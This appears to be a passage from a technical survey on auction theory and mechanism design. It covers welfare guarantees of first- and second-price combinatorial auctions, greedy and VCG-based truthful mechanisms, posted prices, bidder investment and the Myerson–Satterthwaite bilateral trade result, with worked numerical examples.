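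Bidders must also be able to pay what they bid. If a bidder values an item at 30 but has only 5, she can't bid more than 5, so a rival who values it at 6 may well win. Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore use a lower benchmark when bidders have budgets, one that counts each bidder's contribution to welfare only up to her budget.

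## What is lost when many goods are sold at once?

When an auction sells many items at once, the welfare guarantee depends on how bidders value combinations of items. If bidders need particular combinations, an equilibrium can lose almost all of the optimal welfare. But if no bundle is worth more to a bidder than the sum of its parts, equilibria of separate first-price auctions for the items always achieve at least half of the optimal welfare.

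### A bundle that shuts out a hundred buyers

Suppose a town leases 100 market stalls. A hundred traders each want a different stall and value it at 1. Two companies each value the whole market at 1 and anything less at 0. Each trader bids for her stall, and each company bids for the whole market. The town accepts the compatible bids with the highest total, and winners pay what they bid. The optimal allocation gives every trader her stall, for a welfare of 100.

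Hartline uses an example of this form to show how much welfare such an auction can lose. If both companies bid 1 and the traders bid 0, one company wins, and no bidder can gain by changing only their own bid. To overturn the result alone, a trader would have to bid more than 1, which is more than the stall is worth to her. Welfare is therefore 1 out of a possible 100, and with m items it is 1/m of the optimum.

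The rival company's bid keeps the winner's price at 1. The winner shuts out 100 traders who would gain 1 each, and the price does not reflect this harm, which economists call an unpriced externality. In the terms used for first-price auctions, each trader's critical bid is 1, so the competition adds up to 100. Revenue is only 1, so competitive efficiency is 1/100. The loss occurs without any uncertainty, since everybody knows all the bids. The traders could win by bidding 0.011 each, but only if they all did so together.

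### Why a cruder rule works better

A greedy rule eliminates this bad equilibrium. The town divides each bid by the square root of the number of stalls in the bundle, then accepts bids from the highest result to the lowest, skipping any that overlap with an accepted one. A company's bid of 1 for all 100 stalls now has a score of 0.1, so a single trader can outrank it by bidding 0.11 for one stall. The company's bid is then rejected because it includes her stall, and the other traders can win theirs for almost nothing.

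Dividing each bid by the square root of the number of stalls it covers is a compromise between ranking bids by total amount and ranking them by amount per stall. If the town used the total amount, a bid of 1.01 for all hundred stalls would beat a hundred bids of 1 for one stall each. If it used the amount per stall, a bid of 1.01 for one stall would beat a bid of 100 for the whole market. Either rule could get only about 1/m of the highest possible total, where m is the number of stalls. Lehmann and colleagues proved in 2002 that the square-root rule always gets at least 1/√m of it.

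The proof resembles the one for assigning workers to jobs. Suppose the rule accepts a bid b for s items. This can rule out at most s bids from the optimal set, because those bids don't overlap with each other and each must share an item with the accepted one. Each bid ruled out has a score no higher than b/√s, so if it is for r items, it is at most b·√r/√s. There are at most s of these bids and they cover at most m items in total, so their values of √r add up to at most √(s·m). The bids themselves therefore add up to at most b·√m.

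A good ratio for the submitted bids does not guarantee a good ratio in equilibrium. The town's original rule maximised the total of the bids exactly and still ended up with 1 out of 100. The greedy rule also has the helpful property that losers can't change the outcome by raising their bids together, as long as each stays below the bid she would need to win if only she raised hers. This is because a rejected bid doesn't affect which other bids are accepted. Under the original rule, a hundred traders could change the outcome by each raising their bid from 0 to 0.011.

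We can therefore imagine raising every losing bid to just below its critical bid. The greedy rule still accepts the same bids, so revenue is unchanged and must be at least 1/√m of the highest total of compatible raised bids. This total is at least as large as the competition that bidders face, so competitive efficiency is at least 1/√m. When bidders are uncertain about their rivals' bids, the welfare guarantee may shrink by another factor of 1 − 1/e, as in a first-price auction for one item. Every Bayes–Nash equilibrium therefore achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/√m of the optimal welfare.

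For 100 items this is only 6.3 per cent. Without uncertainty it is 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under exact maximisation. Hartline cites a proof by Dütting and Kesselheim that no auction of this kind in which winners pay their bids can have a competitive efficiency of a higher order than 1/√m. (With other payments, the greedy rule can also be made truthful.)

### Selling each item separately

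In the stall example, each bidder wanted only one bundle. In general, 20 items form about a million bundles, too many for a bidder to bid on each. Sellers therefore often run a separate auction for each item, as on eBay, and a bidder submits 20 bids. Roughgarden's *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* describes a bidder who wants wireless licences for all of California and has no use for partial coverage. In separate auctions, she may pay a lot for half of the licences and get nothing of value, which is known as the exposure problem. Hassidim and colleagues proved in 2011 that, with m items that complement each other in this way, the welfare of an equilibrium can fall to the order of 1/√m of the optimum.

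The positive results need a restriction on values. Suppose someone planning a holiday will either go camping or visit a city, and values three items as follows:

| Plan | Tent | Stove | Hotel voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| City | 0 | 0 | 70 |

A bundle is worth the total under the better plan. The tent and the stove are worth 100 together, but the tent and the voucher only 70. Values of this kind are called fractionally subadditive, or XOS. The formal definition is that there are several lists a, each giving every item j a non-negative number a(j), and

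v(S) = the maximum over all lists a of the sum of a(j) for the items j in S.

XOS values include all submodular values, which have diminishing returns, but they also allow some hidden complements. The stove adds nothing if the holidaymaker has only the voucher, but it adds 30 if she also has the tent.

Subadditive values, for which v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T), form a still larger class. For example, suppose any one of three items is worth 1, any two together are also worth 1, and all three are worth 2. Any way of splitting the three items gives parts worth at least 2 in total, so this is subadditive. It is not XOS, because a list that gave all three items a total of 2 would give some pair at least 4/3, and the pair is worth only 1.

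The table gives the known welfare guarantees for Bayes–Nash equilibria when bidders' values are independent. "Without overbidding" means, roughly, that no bidder bids more for a bundle than it is worth to her.

| Values | First-price auctions | Second-price auctions without overbidding |
|---|---|---|
| XOS | 63% | 50% |
| Subadditive | 50% | 25% |

The lower row comes from Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*. They credit the 50 per cent for XOS values to Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira, who began this line of research in 2008. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) shows by example that both first-price guarantees are tight, even when all bidders know each other's values.

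### A proof for second-price auctions

The guarantee of one half for XOS values has a short proof. Suppose first that bidders know each other's values and don't randomise. Let O be the bundle a bidder receives in the optimal allocation, and let a be the list that determines its value to her. Let p(j) be the highest bid on item j in equilibrium. Now suppose she alone switches to bidding a(j) on each item j in O and 0 on everything else.

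If she wins item j, she pays at most p(j), so the item contributes at least a(j) − p(j) to her payoff. If she loses it, a(j) is at most p(j), so the difference is zero or negative and including it cannot overstate her payoff. Whatever she wins is worth at least its total on list a. Her payoff from switching is therefore at least v(O) minus the highest bids on the items in O. In equilibrium she gets at least as much, and adding up over all bidders gives

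sum of payoffs ≥ optimal welfare − sum of the highest bids.

The payoffs add up to at most the actual welfare. If each bidder's winning bids add up to no more than the value of what she wins, the highest bids also add up to at most the actual welfare. The actual welfare is therefore at least half the optimum.

The imagined bids depend on values but not on what the others bid, so the argument also covers bidders who randomise. As in other smoothness proofs, it extends to private values by letting each bidder invent values for the others. *Liquid Price of Anarchy* (2015) extends the result to bidders with budgets, for equilibria in which no one randomises. It again caps each bidder's contribution to welfare at their budget.

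An example with two people and two rooms shows that the bound of one half is tight. Anna values the north room at 2 and the south room at 1, Ben values them the other way round, and neither has any use for a second room. Suppose Anna bids 1 on the south room, Ben bids 1 on the north room, and both bid 0 on the room they prefer. Each gets their less preferred room for free. Either could win the room they prefer, but they would have to pay 1 for it and would be no better off. Welfare is therefore 2, but it would be 4 if each had the room they prefer.

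### Why the proof needs a ban on overbidding

Without the ban on overbidding, even a second-price auction of one item can have very inefficient equilibria. Suppose a bidder who values the item at 1 bids 100, and a rival who values it at 100 bids 0. The first bidder wins and pays nothing. The rival could win only by paying 100, her full value, so she has nothing to gain by raising her bid. This is therefore an equilibrium, and it achieves 1 per cent of the optimal welfare.

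With one item, this bidder takes a pointless risk, because a bid above her value can never earn her more than a truthful one and may lose her money. With several items, Roughgarden and colleagues point out that overbidding can make sense. Suppose a bidder wants only one of two rooms and values either at 10. The strict version of the ban requires her bids on any bundle to add up to no more than what the bundle is worth to her, so she can't bid 8 on each room. But those bids may be sensible if she expects to win only one.

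Feldman and colleagues show that their guarantee of 25 per cent also holds under a weaker ban, which only requires that, on average, a bidder's winning bids don't exceed the value of what she wins. Neither ban guarantees much when items are complements. The strict ban would prevent a bidder who wants only a complete pair of shoes from bidding on either shoe.

### Better guarantees in first-price auctions

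First-price auctions need no such ban, since a winner who overbids has to pay for it. The same proof works with one change. Bidding the full list would leave the bidder no profit, so she multiplies every number on it by the random t from the proof for a single item. Each item j in O then contributes at least (1 − 1/e)·a(j) − p(j) to her expected payoff. Summing as before gives

sum of payoffs ≥ (1 − 1/e) · optimal welfare − revenue.

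In first-price auctions, the winners pay the highest bids, so payoffs and revenue add up exactly to welfare, which is therefore at least 63 per cent of the optimum. For second-price auctions, the proof has to count welfare twice, once to cover the payoffs and once to cover the highest bids. Roughgarden and colleagues present the general version as a composition theorem, which states that when bidders with XOS preferences take part in several smooth auctions at once, the guarantee is the same as for a single auction.

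The higher guarantee of 86.5 per cent for one item with independent values does not carry over to many items. In 1979, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber studied an example with n bidders and n items. Each bidder wants only one item, values each item at 1, and may bid on only one. With two bidders, it is an equilibrium for each to pick an item at random and choose a random bid that is at most x with probability x/(1 − x), for x up to 1/2. Every bid in this range earns an expected payoff of 1/2. Half the time both bidders pick the same item and the other stays unsold, so expected welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With ten bidders, expected welfare is 65 per cent of the maximum, and this share approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows.

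If nobody randomises, separate first-price auctions are fully efficient in equilibrium, even with complements. Such equilibria rarely exist, however.

For subadditive values there may be no list to bid from. Feldman and colleagues instead have the bidder draw a set of imaginary prices for the items in O from the distribution of her rivals' highest bids, and bid these amounts. She wins the items where her bid exceeds the real price and misses the rest. Her bids and the real prices come from the same distribution, so, ties aside, the bundle she wins and the bundle she misses have the same expected value. By subadditivity, the values of the two bundles add up to at least v(O), so the bundle she wins is worth at least half of v(O) in expectation. She pays at most the sum of her bids, which on average equals the sum of the real prices. Adding up over all bidders gives the guarantee of one half.

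This proof relies on bidders' values being independent, as do the proofs in which players invent types for the others. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden showed that when values are correlated, the loss in second-price auctions can grow without limit as the number of bidders increases, even if no one overbids.

### What no simple auction can guarantee

Roughgarden's *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* shows that, for subadditive values, no simple auction has a better worst-case guarantee than separate first-price auctions. The argument uses communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to solve a problem when each knows only part of the input. Here each bidder knows her own value for every bundle, and the problem is to find out together how much welfare is possible.

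Suppose 100 bidders with subadditive values are bidding on many items, and they know that the optimal welfare is either at least 200 or at most 101. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira proved that to find out which, the bidders must in the worst case exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of items. This holds even if a helper who knows all the values gives them a hint that they can check.

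Suppose that every equilibrium of some simple auction achieved at least 60 per cent of the optimum. The helper could announce an equilibrium, and each bidder would check privately whether she could gain by switching, then report her expected value. If these values added up to at least 120, the optimum could not be 101 or less, and if they added up to less than 120, it could not be 200. The bidders would have solved the problem with a short conversation, which contradicts the theorem. A guarantee of 50 per cent creates no contradiction, because an equilibrium welfare of 100 or 101 would be consistent with both cases. The same reasoning with more bidders rules out every guarantee above 50 per cent.

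The argument requires a short description of the equilibrium. An exact equilibrium may involve randomising over an enormous number of bids, but sampling from it gives an approximate equilibrium in which each bidder randomises over relatively few. The sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible bids. This logarithm is roughly proportional to m if bidders name one price per item, but exponential in m if they name a price for every bundle. Roughgarden's limit therefore applies to approximate equilibria of simple auctions, and a seller who wants to guarantee more than half needs a complicated auction.

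For values with arbitrary complements, the same method shows that no simple auction can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum as the number of items grows. For submodular values, separate first-price auctions guarantee 63 per cent of the optimum, and Roughgarden and colleagues used the method to show that no simple auction can guarantee more than 1 − 1/(2e), or about 82 per cent. They listed the best possible guarantee as an open question.

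Limits on computation work in a similar way. In a congestion game, it is easy to check whether a given outcome is an equilibrium in which no player randomises, and to calculate its cost. If every such equilibrium were close to optimal, any one of them would be a short proof that no outcome has a much lower cost. For problems where even approximating the lowest cost is NP-hard, most computer scientists believe that such proofs don't always exist. Roughgarden uses this assumption to derive lower bounds on the price of anarchy without constructing a game that has a bad equilibrium. The bounds are weaker than those from explicit examples, but they also apply to other games built on the same optimisation problem, which makes them relevant to anyone designing road tolls.

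### One number per bidder

Some mechanisms reduce a bidder's whole strategy to a single number. Under Frank Kelly's rule for sharing a divisible resource, such as the capacity of a data link, each user names a payment and receives a share of the resource equal to her share of total payments. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that if each user's value rises at a constant or decreasing rate as her share grows, the equilibrium achieves at least 3/4 of the optimal welfare.

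Suppose the whole link is worth 100 to one large user and 50 to a crowd of small ones, and everyone's value is proportional to her share. In equilibrium, the large user pays 25 and the crowd pays 25 in total, so each side gets half. If the large user paid 1 more, her share would rise by about one percentage point, which is worth about 1 to her. She doesn't pay more because a higher payment also raises the price of the half she already has. Welfare is 50 + 25 = 75, but it would be 100 if she got the whole link.

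Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, generalise the rule. A user who bids θ gets a share proportional to θ^(1/α), where α is a parameter between 0 and 1, and everybody pays the same price per unit. The equilibrium then achieves at least

(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²

of the optimal welfare, and this is tight. Kelly's rule is the case α = 1. The guarantee rises to 89 per cent for α = 1/4 and 99 per cent for α = 1/100, because a slightly higher bid now brings a much larger share.

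Moving fully to an auction in which the highest bidders share the resource equally can undo this gain. In an example by Caragiannis and colleagues, each of n users gets a value of 1 from a share of 1/n and has no use for more. If winners must pay their full bids, one equilibrium has two users bidding 1 and the rest bidding 0. Welfare is then 2, although n is possible.

Online advertisers may take part in millions of auctions a day, so they also often rely on a single number. Their software estimates what each advertising slot is worth and multiplies each estimate by this number, called the pacing multiplier, to get the bids. In *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026) study first-price auctions in which each advertiser chooses her multiplier to maximise her own profit. They prove that every equilibrium without randomisation achieves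 at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most e/(e − 1). Their proof uses the same random t as before, which is itself a pacing multiplier.

Even the best equilibrium may do no better. Suppose a large advertiser values each of 272 slots at 1, and nobody else wants 100 of them. The k-th of the other 172 slots also attracts two small rivals, who each value it at slightly more than k/(100 + k) and bid that much. To win the first k contested slots, the large advertiser would need a multiplier above k/(100 + k), and she would have to pay that rate for the 100 uncontested slots too. Her profit would be slightly below (100 + k)·(1 − k/(100 + k)) = 100, which is what she gets by bidding nothing. She therefore leaves the contested slots to her rivals, and welfare is about 172 out of a possible 272, or 63 per cent. If she could bid on each slot separately, she would outbid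 the rivals everywhere and still get the uncontested slots for free.

The guarantee applies only when such an equilibrium exists, and one may not exist even with two advertisers and two slots. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The model also leaves out budgets, although limiting spending is the main reason advertisers use pacing. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues expect that bounding the loss with budgets will require new techniques, because a budget links a bidder's spending across items and the proof treats each item separately.

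## What can a truthful mechanism guarantee when the best allocation is too hard to compute?

The guarantee depends mostly on how complicated the bidders' preferences are. If each bidder wants just one bundle, a fast truthful auction can achieve essentially the best ratio possible for any fast algorithm. For submodular or XOS values, fast algorithms achieve a constant fraction of the optimum when bidders are honest, but the best truthful mechanism known at the end of 2026 achieves a fraction that shrinks very slowly as the number of items grows. A seller who knows how the bidders' values are distributed can instead post prices and get half of the optimal welfare on average.

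### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

Suppose a town rents out a hall and the garden next to it. Red values the hall at 10, Blue values the garden at 8, and Green values the two together at 19 but has no use for just one. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism asks for everyone's values, picks the allocation with the highest total, and charges each bidder for the loss she causes the others. Green gets both, because 19 is more than 18. The others would have 18 without her and have nothing with her, so she pays 18 and gains 1. If Green's value were 17, Red and Blue would win. Red would pay 9, because the others would have 17 without her and 8 with her, and Blue would pay 7.

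A bidder cannot gain by lying. Her payoff is her value for what she gets, plus the others' reported values for what they get, minus the highest total value the others could have reached without her. She cannot influence the amount subtracted, and if she reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of the first two terms.

This proof needs the exact optimum, which is NP-hard to find even when every bidder wants only one bundle. The mechanism also has to solve the problem again for each winner, leaving her out, to compute her payment.

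### Approximation with the same payments

Suppose the town instead ranks bids by amount per item and accepts them greedily. Red offers 10 per item, Green 9.5 and Blue 8. Red gets the hall, which rules out Green, and Blue gets the garden. Welfare is 18, or 95 per cent of the optimum.

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham (2002) use these numbers in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* to show what happens if the auctioneer keeps the VCG formula. The greedy rule would choose Green if Red were absent, and the others would then have 19 instead of 8. Red therefore pays the difference, 11, for a hall that she values at 10. If she bids 9 instead, Green wins and Red pays nothing.

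Red's lie raises welfare from 18 to 19. Under VCG payments, a lie is profitable only if it raises the total of the liar's true value and the others' reported values, so a profitable lie corrects a mistake by the algorithm. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) proposes a mechanism that explicitly lets bidders improve on the algorithm's output. Without that option, bidders have to guess what the others will report. If they guess wrong, the outcome may be worse than the algorithm's ratio suggests, because the ratio applies only to the reported values.

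Nisan and Ronen also prove that essentially all reasonable approximations for combinatorial auctions are not truthful with VCG payments. The exceptions are algorithms that find the exact best allocation within a fixed set. For these, the proof of truthfulness works as before, with fewer allocations.

Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira used this idea in 2005 for bidders with subadditive values. Their mechanism considers only allocations that give everything to one bidder or at most one item to each. With m items, it secures at least 1/(2√m) of the optimal welfare. The proof divides bidders into large ones, who get at least √m items in the optimal allocation, and small ones, who get fewer. There are at most √m large bidders, so if they account for at least half of the optimal welfare, one of them accounts for at least 1/(2√m) of it. Otherwise the small bidders account for at least half. By subadditivity,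 each small bidder's best item is worth at least 1/√m of her bundle, so giving each of them only that item also achieves the bound.

Restricting the allocations can weaken the guarantee considerably. For auctions of many identical units, a fast algorithm that ignores incentives can get as close to the optimum as we like, but *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2006) shows that fast mechanisms with VCG payments can guarantee half of the optimum and no more.

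### Changing the payments instead

Lehmann and colleagues kept the greedy rule and changed the payments. They assumed each bidder wants one particular bundle. An allocation rule is monotone if a winner would still win after offering more money or asking for fewer items. Under a monotone rule, each winner pays her critical bid, the lowest bid that would still have won, and losers pay nothing. Red wins as long as she bids more than Green's 9.5 per item, so she pays 9.5 instead of 11. Blue pays nothing, because Green would lose to Red even if Blue did not bid.

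As in the scheduling mechanism with second-price payments, a bidder's offer now affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she has no reason to misstate her value. Asking for a different bundle does not help either, because a bundle that lacks something she needs is worthless to her, and one that adds items to those she needs has a critical bid at least as high.

Since everyone reports honestly, the algorithm's ratio holds for the true values. The square-root rule from the market-stall example is also monotone, so it keeps its guarantee of 1/√m. Here it would rank Green first and charge her about 14.1. Lehmann and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm, truthful or not, can do substantially better than 1/√m. Requiring truthfulness therefore barely lowers the best worst-case guarantee a fast algorithm can give. With 100 stalls the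 guarantee is 10 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent when winners pay their bids and must guess what their rivals will do. *EconCSLib* (2026), an AI-assisted project, has translated these auction theorems into the proof checker Lean.

The repair fails for bidders who are interested in more than one bundle. Suppose Red values the hall at 12, while Green values either place at 10 and both together at 30. If Green is honest, the per-item rule gives her both places for 24, and she gains 6. If she claims both are worth only 23, Red gets the hall, and she gets the garden for nothing and gains 10. This time the lie lowers welfare, from 30 to 22.

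No other payments can make this greedy rule truthful. Suppose Red bids 10 for the hall, and Green wants either the garden alone, which she values at less than 10, or both. The rule gives her both exactly when she values them at more than 20 together. A truthful mechanism has to offer her a price for each outcome that doesn't depend on her bid, since she could otherwise lie to lower it. If she values the garden at 9.9 and both at 20.1, she must prefer both, so adding the hall can cost her at most 10.2. If she values the garden at 0 and both at 19.9, she must prefer the garden alone, so adding the hall must cost at least 19.9. No pair of prices can meet both conditions.

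### The record for submodular and XOS bidders

Researchers have made much more progress with randomised mechanisms. These are usually required to be universally truthful, which means that bidders do best by being honest whatever random choices the mechanism makes. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) lists the successive records and adds the latest one, which holds for XOS and therefore also for submodular values. The middle column gives the factor by which the optimum may exceed the mechanism's welfare, up to a constant. The last column sets the constant to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms.

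| Year | Loss factor, up to a constant | At a million items |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 (deterministic) | √m | 1,000 |
| 2006 | (log m)² | 397 |
| 2007 | log m · log log m | 86 |
| 2012 | log m | 20 |
| 2016 | √(log m) | 4.5 |
| 2019 | (log log m)³ | 80 |
| 2021 | (log log m)² | 19 |
| 2026 | log log m | 4.3 |

The true constants could change the last column a lot, but it shows that some of these records mean little for markets of realistic size. By this reckoning, the 2019 bound beats the 2016 one only when the number of items has more than 100 million digits, while the 2026 bound beats it from about 65,000 items. The records matter mainly for the open question of whether a fast truthful mechanism can secure any constant fraction. For subadditive bidders, Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla reached a factor of (log log m)³ in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (2020).

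The factor log log m in the latest result arises because the mechanism must learn prices before it sells. Rubinstein and Singla's mechanism orders the buyers randomly and divides them into blocks. It chooses each item's price from about log m levels, and a number of blocks proportional to log log m is enough to learn which levels work. Only the last block can buy at these prices, so the mechanism loses most of the welfare that earlier buyers could have added. With some probability, it instead offers all the items as a single bundle.

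The best known deterministic mechanisms do much worse, with a factor of about √(m/log m). *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) proves that for XOS bidders the factor must grow at least like (m/log m)^(1/5) if communication is limited and honesty has to be best however the others behave. This honesty requirement is demanding in an auction with several rounds, because a spiteful rival could react to a bidder's honest first message in a way that hurts her. Qiu's bound does not cover the more common definition of truthfulness, which requires honesty to be best only when rivals follow the mechanism's instructions for some values they might have.

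With two bidders, assigning each item by coin toss achieves half of the optimum on average. Qiu's mechanism raises this to 61.8 per cent for submodular values. It hands out some items at random. For each remaining item, both bidders report how much it would add to their value, and whoever reports more may buy it for the amount the other reported.

### Posted prices

A shop with fixed prices is truthful without any clever payment formula, since a buyer can do no better than to take what she likes best at those prices. Suppose a seller has one item and buyers arrive one after another. Their values are independent, and the seller knows the distributions. Let M be the expected highest value, and set the price p at M/2. Let π be the probability that the item sells. Then

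expected revenue = π · M/2.

Each buyer finds the item still available with probability at least 1 − π, and this does not depend on her own value. Her expected surplus is therefore at least 1 − π times the expected amount by which her value exceeds the price, counting zero if it does not. Added over all buyers, these excesses are at least the highest value minus p, so

expected surplus ≥ (1 − π) · (M − p) = (1 − π) · M/2.

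Welfare is the sum of revenue and surplus, so it is at least M/2, half of the expected optimum. Revenue accounts for most of this guarantee if the item usually sells. If it usually goes unsold, most buyers have the chance to buy it, and their surplus provides the rest.

With two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, M is 2/3 and the price is 1/3. Expected welfare is 16/27, or 89 per cent of the optimum. But the guarantee of one half is tight. Suppose the first buyer always values the item at 1, and the second values it at 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise at 0. The expected highest value is 1.99. Selling to the first buyer yields 1, and waiting for the second also yields 1 on average, so no price achieves more than 50.3 per cent of the optimum.

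Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014), in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*, extended the guarantee of one half to any number of items and to XOS buyers arriving in any order. They price each item at half its average contribution to the optimal welfare, measured by the list that determines the value of its owner's bundle. If the item sells, the seller gets this price. If it does not, the buyer who would own it in the optimum could have bought it and, on average, kept the other half as surplus. She does not know which items she would own in the optimum, but she could choose a bundle by inventing values for the other buyers, as in the proofs for private information. Her favourite bundle is at least as good for her as that one.

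### What the seller must know

The seller needs to know the distributions or have samples from them, and must solve the hard optimisation problem of finding good allocations for the sampled values before the sale. Feldman and colleagues show that the seller can use a fast approximation algorithm for this step and still guarantee half of what the algorithm achieves, apart from a small error. For XOS values, a known algorithm achieves 1 − 1/e of the optimum, so the guarantee is about 32 per cent of the optimum. Each buyer also has to find her favourite bundle at the posted prices, which can itself be hard.

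Averages are hard to estimate from samples when rare events dominate them. If an item contributes 1 on most days but a million on one day in 100,000, its average contribution is about 11, yet a hundred samples will almost certainly show only ones. A price at which the item sells half the time avoids this problem. In the proof for one item, π is then 1/2, so revenue is p/2, surplus is at least (M − p)/2, and their sum is again at least M/2, whatever p is.

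Dütting and colleagues extended this idea to many items in *Online Combinatorial Allocations and Auctions with Few Samples* (2024), using a number of samples polynomial in the size of the market. Rubinstein and Singla reduced the number of samples to the order of log log m per buyer and made the computation fast, while still guaranteeing almost half of the optimum. Their method uses random prices, and each item needs to sell about half the time only on average over those prices. With a single sample per buyer, their truthful guarantee falls to the order of 1/log log m of the optimum.

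One sample is enough for a constant fraction if the seller can see each buyer's true values when the buyer arrives. Chawla and Dang prove a guarantee of 1/120 for subadditive values in this case in *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations* (2026), though they did not try to optimise the number. Cristi and Zhang show in *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) that even a seller who knows the distributions cannot guarantee one half for such buyers.

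### When bidders invest beforehand

All these guarantees assume that the bidders' values are fixed. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2023) shows that an algorithm with an approximation ratio of 99 per cent can lose almost all of the possible welfare if a bidder can first spend money to raise her value.

Their example is equivalent to loading a lorry that can carry 10 tonnes. Ida's cargo weighs 4 tonnes, and shipping it is worth 1 to her. Jon's weighs 6 tonnes and is worth 100, and Kim's weighs 5 tonnes and is worth 50. If one cargo accounts for at least 99 per cent of the total value, the algorithm loads only that cargo. Otherwise it finds the best load exactly. The algorithm is monotone, so critical payments make it truthful, and it always achieves at least 99 per cent of the optimum.

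At first the algorithm loads both Ida's and Jon's cargo. Ida pays nothing, because her cargo fits next to Jon's no matter how much hers is worth. Suppose she can spend 20,000 to raise its value to 20,002. This increases her profit from 1 to 2, so she does it, and the algorithm then leaves Jon's cargo behind. Welfare is now 20,002 out of a possible 20,102, or over 99 per cent, but after subtracting the 20,000 she spent, it is 2 out of a possible 102. With more extreme numbers, the ratio after costs approaches zero.

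The problem arises because Ida does not pay for the harm her investment does to Jon. Akbarpour and colleagues call this harm a confirming negative externality. A change in a bidder's values is confirming if it raises her value for the outcome she already gets by at least as much as for any other outcome. If no confirming change reduces the combined payoff of the other bidders and the seller, the approximation ratio still holds when one bidder can invest.

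Suppose a bidder needs a value of p to win and can reach p + c by spending c. If she could reach p for free, the original guarantee would apply. Going from p to p + c adds c to both her value and her costs, so net welfare can fall only if the algorithm's new allocation gives the other bidders less value. Some loss to them is tolerable if welfare was above the guaranteed level. The ratio β still holds exactly when this loss never exceeds W − β·W∗, where W is the algorithm's welfare before the change and W∗ is the optimal welfare.

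A greedy rule meets the condition. It loads cargo in order of value per tonne until something does not fit, then chooses the more valuable of that load and the single most valuable cargo. This guarantees at least half of the optimum, with or without investment. In the example, Ida's cargo must be worth more per tonne than Kim's, which is worth 10, to get on the lorry, so she would have to pay 40. The investment is no longer worthwhile, and the lorry carries only Jon's cargo, for a welfare of 100 out of a possible 102.

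A ratio close to 1 can also hold under investment. Akbarpour and colleagues examined a well-known family of fast algorithms for this loading problem that get as close to the optimum as the user likes, and found that investment can reduce their guarantee to zero. The algorithms compare candidate loads using rounded values, which makes small cargoes count for nothing when another cargo is very valuable. Comparing the loads by their actual values and breaking ties in a consistent way restores the guarantee but makes the algorithms slower.

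When several bidders invest, even exact optimisation with VCG payments can lead to an inefficient outcome. Suppose a lorry has room either for one cargo worth 10 or for two others, whose owners can each spend 1 to raise their cargo's value from 0 to 9. If both invest, net welfare is 16. But if neither expects the other to invest, neither does, and welfare stays at 10.

The theorem also does not cover randomised algorithms. Suppose an algorithm loads the lorry optimally or leaves it empty, each with probability one half, and a lone bidder can spend 2 to raise her value from 0 to 3. She expects to get only 1.5 back, so she does not invest, and welfare is 0 when it could have been 3 − 2 = 1. The best truthful mechanisms known for XOS bidders are randomised, so the theorem does not show that their guarantees still hold when bidders can invest.

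## How much trade is lost when buyer and seller keep their values private?

A designer who knows how both values are distributed can always secure at least half of the first-best gains from trade. Tossing a coin to decide who names the price requires no such knowledge of the designer and always secures at least 37 per cent. The gains from trade are the buyer's value minus the seller's if the item changes hands, and zero if it does not, so they measure the improvement over not trading. (Total welfare would also count the seller's value for an item she simply keeps, which makes every mechanism look better.)

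With one item, one buyer and one seller, finding the best allocation is trivial. The difficulty is giving both traders an incentive to report their values honestly when no outside party can subsidize the trade.

### Why some worthwhile trades fail

Suppose each side's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value. Both sides report their values honestly and every worthwhile trade happens, but each trade needs a subsidy as large as the gain it creates. The subsidy averages 1/6 across all buyer-seller pairs. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no mechanism can achieve full efficiency with a smaller average subsidy.

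A buyer can always pretend to have a slightly lower value and keep the difference whenever he trades. His expected payoff must therefore rise with his value at a rate no lower than his probability of trading. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. Adding this up from 0 to v gives him a payoff of at least v²/2, which is the entire expected gain from trading with him. The same argument applies to the seller, so each side must receive the whole gain on average, and together they would need twice the gain that trade produces.

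Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can carry out every worthwhile trade if participation is voluntary, nobody provides a subsidy, and the buyer's and seller's values are independent with positive density on two overlapping intervals. The result can fail without the density condition. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a price of 2 brings about the only worthwhile trade.

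The theorem does not quantify the loss. In the example with uniform values, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under the second-best mechanism, trade occurs exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades then fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the mechanism still achieves 27/32 of the first-best gains, or about 84 per cent.

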